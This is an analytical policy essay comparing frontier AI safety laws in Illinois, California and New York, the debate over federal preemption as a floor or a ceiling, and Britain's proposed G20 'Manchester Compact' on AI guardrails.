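From 2028, large developers covered by Illinois's law must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its frontier AI framework, and whether it published the required transparency reports. METR calls this a procedural audit because the auditor does not have to judge whether the models are safe.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model with 50 questions about biological weapons. If the developer skips the test for one release, the auditor should find out, and must report the reasons and recommend a correction. But if the developer asks all 50 questions, it passes the audit even if they are too crude to reveal a dangerous model.

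Such an audit is still worth having. In all three states, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined only if the authorities learn of the breach. Without an audit, they depend largely on whistleblowers, the company's own reports or something going visibly wrong.

The law requires auditors to know frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer and charge a fee that does not depend on what they find. The developer must give them the material they reasonably need, but can make them read it on its premises and forbid copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the developer still chooses the auditor, the auditor may have an incentive to be lenient in order to be hired again the next year.

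New York's first bill required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after strong opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. California's final law only requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

For now, this difference means a developer needs one audit a year, because the other two states have no audit of their own. New York officials may benefit from the Illinois audit, since a company can use much the same framework in all three states and they can read the published report to see whether the company kept its promises. Costs would rise faster if New York created its own audit with a different reporting year and different rules on who may conduct it. New York could avoid this by accepting the Illinois report and asking the auditor to cover any extra points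 in New York's law.

### Agreement without a common legislature

CSIS compared nine frameworks. Six were state bills, including SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments that AI companies signed before a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal from Anthropic.

All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them and make the framework public in some form. They differ on which companies have duties, how large a model must be, which risks they cover and how much harm counts as a catastrophe. CSIS describes this as agreement on how to govern a model but not on what to govern.

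The agreement among all nine frameworks is less striking than it seems, because two-thirds of them are bills from American states whose legislators coordinated with one another, and Anthropic wrote its proposal to influence those legislators. The comparison also leaves out China. The shared duty to publish a framework varies in what it requires. The states require developers to publish the framework itself, with redactions, while the EU's signatories give theirs to the AI Office and publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

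These rules are similar even though most of them came from different legislatures. CSIS doubts that other governments simply copied the EU, and points out that the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part almost everywhere. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. The states' figure of 10^26 FLOP came from President Biden's 2023 executive order and remains in their rules even though the order was repealed.

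New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, and later amended it to match California's law much more closely.

| | New York's earlier version | California's SB 53 | New York's final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
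| Casualties in a catastrophe | At least 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Loss of control | Not included | Included | Included |
| Distilled models | Included above $5 million in computing costs | No separate rule | No separate rule |

Opponents of the amendments were only partly right that Hochul had watered down the law. New York gave up its rule on distilled models, but it lowered the casualty threshold and added loss of control to the risks the law covers. It also kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's. The most regrettable loss was the whistleblower protection in an early version. California's special protections cover employees based in California, so a safety researcher in a New York office cannot rely on them.

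Because the laws matched, developers did not have to apply two definitions of a catastrophe. New York achieved this by copying text from another state's law, without a federal law or a treaty.

### The case for equal strictness

Companies mainly object to the cost of following many laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

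CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Very few of those laws concern frontier models, since Illinois's frontier-model law was only the third a year later. A hospital that uses AI in twenty states may well face a costly mixture of rules, but that does not show that three similar laws heavily burden developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

Regulatory arbitrage is a better argument for a uniform standard in theory, since governments may weaken their rules to attract companies from stricter places. But a company can't escape the EU's or Illinois's duties by moving its head office to Texas, because the EU's depend on whether it sells its model in the EU and Illinois's on whether it operates one in the state.

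A developer would rarely save money by leaving a state to avoid an audit. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year, all from Americans and spread across the states in proportion to population. Illinois has about 4% of the country's people, so the developer earns about $20 million there. If an audit costs $2 million, the developer would give up $20 million in sales to avoid it. Smaller companies have less to lose by leaving, but the revenue test already exempts them from the audit.

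Arbitrage is more plausible for rules about training a model or using it inside the company, because a developer can do both without having customers in the place that made the rule. It could train the model in a country with looser rules, use it there for its own research and never offer it in the stricter country.

The strongest argument for making the rules equally strict everywhere is that harm crosses borders. For example, thieves could steal a model's weights from a careless company and use them to harm people abroad. The victims' own government may have had strict security rules, and the victims can't vote in the country where the company is based.

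### The case for letting strictness vary

CSIS considers the states useful test beds for AI rules. The strictest proposals failed, including SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, and more modest ones became law. So far, this shows which bills legislators will pass but provides little evidence about which laws prevent harm. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the other two have not taken effect. If Congress replaced all three now, it would do so before anyone could see how well they work.

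States may also have different priorities. Illinois accepted the cost of audits, and California did not. Neither choice is obviously wrong while nobody knows how much audits improve safety.

Variation among state laws also limits the damage from a weak rule. A national law that used SB 53's definitions would not have covered the Hugging Face hack anywhere in the country, and only Congress could have fixed it. With separate laws, one state can correct the mistake and others can copy the correction, although people in the remaining states have to wait for their own laws to change.

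### A minimum or a maximum

Much of the dispute is about what a common rule would forbid. A uniform minimum, or floor, forbids weaker rules, while a uniform maximum, or ceiling, forbids stricter ones. If Congress chose an audit every two years as the common level, a state could still require annual audits under a floor but not under a ceiling.

| Type of federal rule | State that wants no audit | State that wants one every year |
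|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum | None | Every two years |
| Both | Every two years | Every two years |

A national minimum standard is enough to address regulatory arbitrage and harm from places with weak rules, but only a maximum frees companies from stricter states' requirements. People who agree that the country needs "one standard" can therefore disagree about whether states should be allowed to exceed it. Illinois already applies a maximum within the state. Its law reserves the regulation of frontier AI to the state government, so Chicago cannot add its own requirements.

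A minimum standard works well for developers when states' stricter rules differ only in degree. For example, a company that is audited every year also satisfies a state that requires an audit every two years. A minimum works less well when states add different kinds of requirements. If two states each required an auditor licensed by their own agency, a company might need two audits of the same documents.

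Congress could set a minimum frequency for audits and let states require more frequent ones, but make every state accept any auditor who met the federal qualifications. Audit frequency would then vary by state, which a company can plan for, while one set of rules would determine who could do the audits.

### Preemption in the United States

Efforts in Washington to preempt state AI laws, or displace them with federal law, have run into difficulty over the past two years. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money.

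An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois both completed their laws after this order. The administration had more success in Utah, where a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, died in the state senate after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator and will join the senate himself.

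In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens". The states would keep some powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This standard is close to a maximum on strictness, since its purpose is to remove stricter rules.

The House draft of June 2026 offered more in exchange for preempting state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed federal duties for frontier developers and limited the preemption to three years, which would have given Congress a reason to return to the subject.

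Opponents said that the states would lose more than they gained. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written but thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

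Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on the same subjects. The sponsors argue that developers need clear rules and that the country should avoid a patchwork of state ones (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, also feared that the technology would outpace Congress if lawmakers waited.

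The consumer group Public Knowledge supported the new version. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledged the stronger oversight but objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. That omission would matter more if the federal standard were a maximum, because the states might not be able to fill the gap.

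Federal rules that preempt state laws can still be strict. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. By October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, had also proposed a frontier AI framework. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a review of her framework for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the state laws. In his view, experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork of laws is costly and confusing.

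The House bill has since moved the other way. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Illinois could probably keep its yearly audit if the federal law required audits less often. The outcome is less clear for a state law that was stricter in one respect and weaker in another, such as one that required more frequent audits but let companies keep the reports secret. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, and courts might have to settle such cases.

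Floor preemption gives the industry much less of what it wanted. Broadband Breakfast asks whether it would leave companies with the same patchwork as before. Companies would at least gain a common set of federal duties, and some states might decide that these were enough, but others could still add their own requirements.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. President Trump could veto a bill that left strict state laws in place, and his framework suggests he might.

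Even if Congress succeeded in setting a maximum, American developers that sell in Europe would still have to follow the EU's rules, which start at a lower threshold and cover more risks. Congress can remove the differences between Illinois and California, but these are smaller than the differences between either state and the EU.

### Rules that one country cannot enforce alone

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger federal rules in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

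David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large developer can afford resident evaluators more easily than a small rival can. But the waiting period would hurt the leading companies most, because it would delay their use of the strongest models.

Whatever its merits, a waiting period would work poorly as state law. If only California imposed one, a company could do the work in Nevada. If only the United States did, a foreign competitor could gain up to three months with each generation of models. Transparency reports, by contrast, are useful even if only California requires them.

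### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that would work as a minimum. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

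- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are aims, so countries could meet them with different laws. The second is the easiest to meet, because the EU and the three states already require some disclosure and incident reports. California and New York would have to do more to meet the third, because they let developers decide whether to have an outside evaluation. An Illinois audit might not fully meet it either, since an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without checking whether those procedures control the risks.

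The first guardrail is the hardest to verify. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and has found no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A government can require developers to keep control of their models, but it cannot yet name a test that would show they had done so. For now, the compact could require evidence that people can interrupt a model in specified situations, and tighten that requirement as the science improves.

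The wording is broad enough that a government could sign the compact and change nothing. The institute plans to publish more detailed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If the standards specify, for example, what an independent expert must be allowed to see, other governments will be able to check whether a signatory has complied. More detail will also give countries more to disagree about, and G20 agreements are not legally binding.

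Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to agree to a minimum standard. Most leading developers are in those two countries, so a standard that left out either would miss many of the companies it was meant for. The two countries are very unlikely to share a full rulebook, because the White House prefers light rules and China uses detailed state control. They are more likely to agree on a short list of minimum duties, since each could keep its own system on top of them.

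*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, although members of parliament are pressing for stronger domestic oversight. Waiting could spare British companies a change of rules later, but Britain could set an example by legislating before countries agree on a common minimum. California passed its law without waiting for New York, which then had a law to copy.
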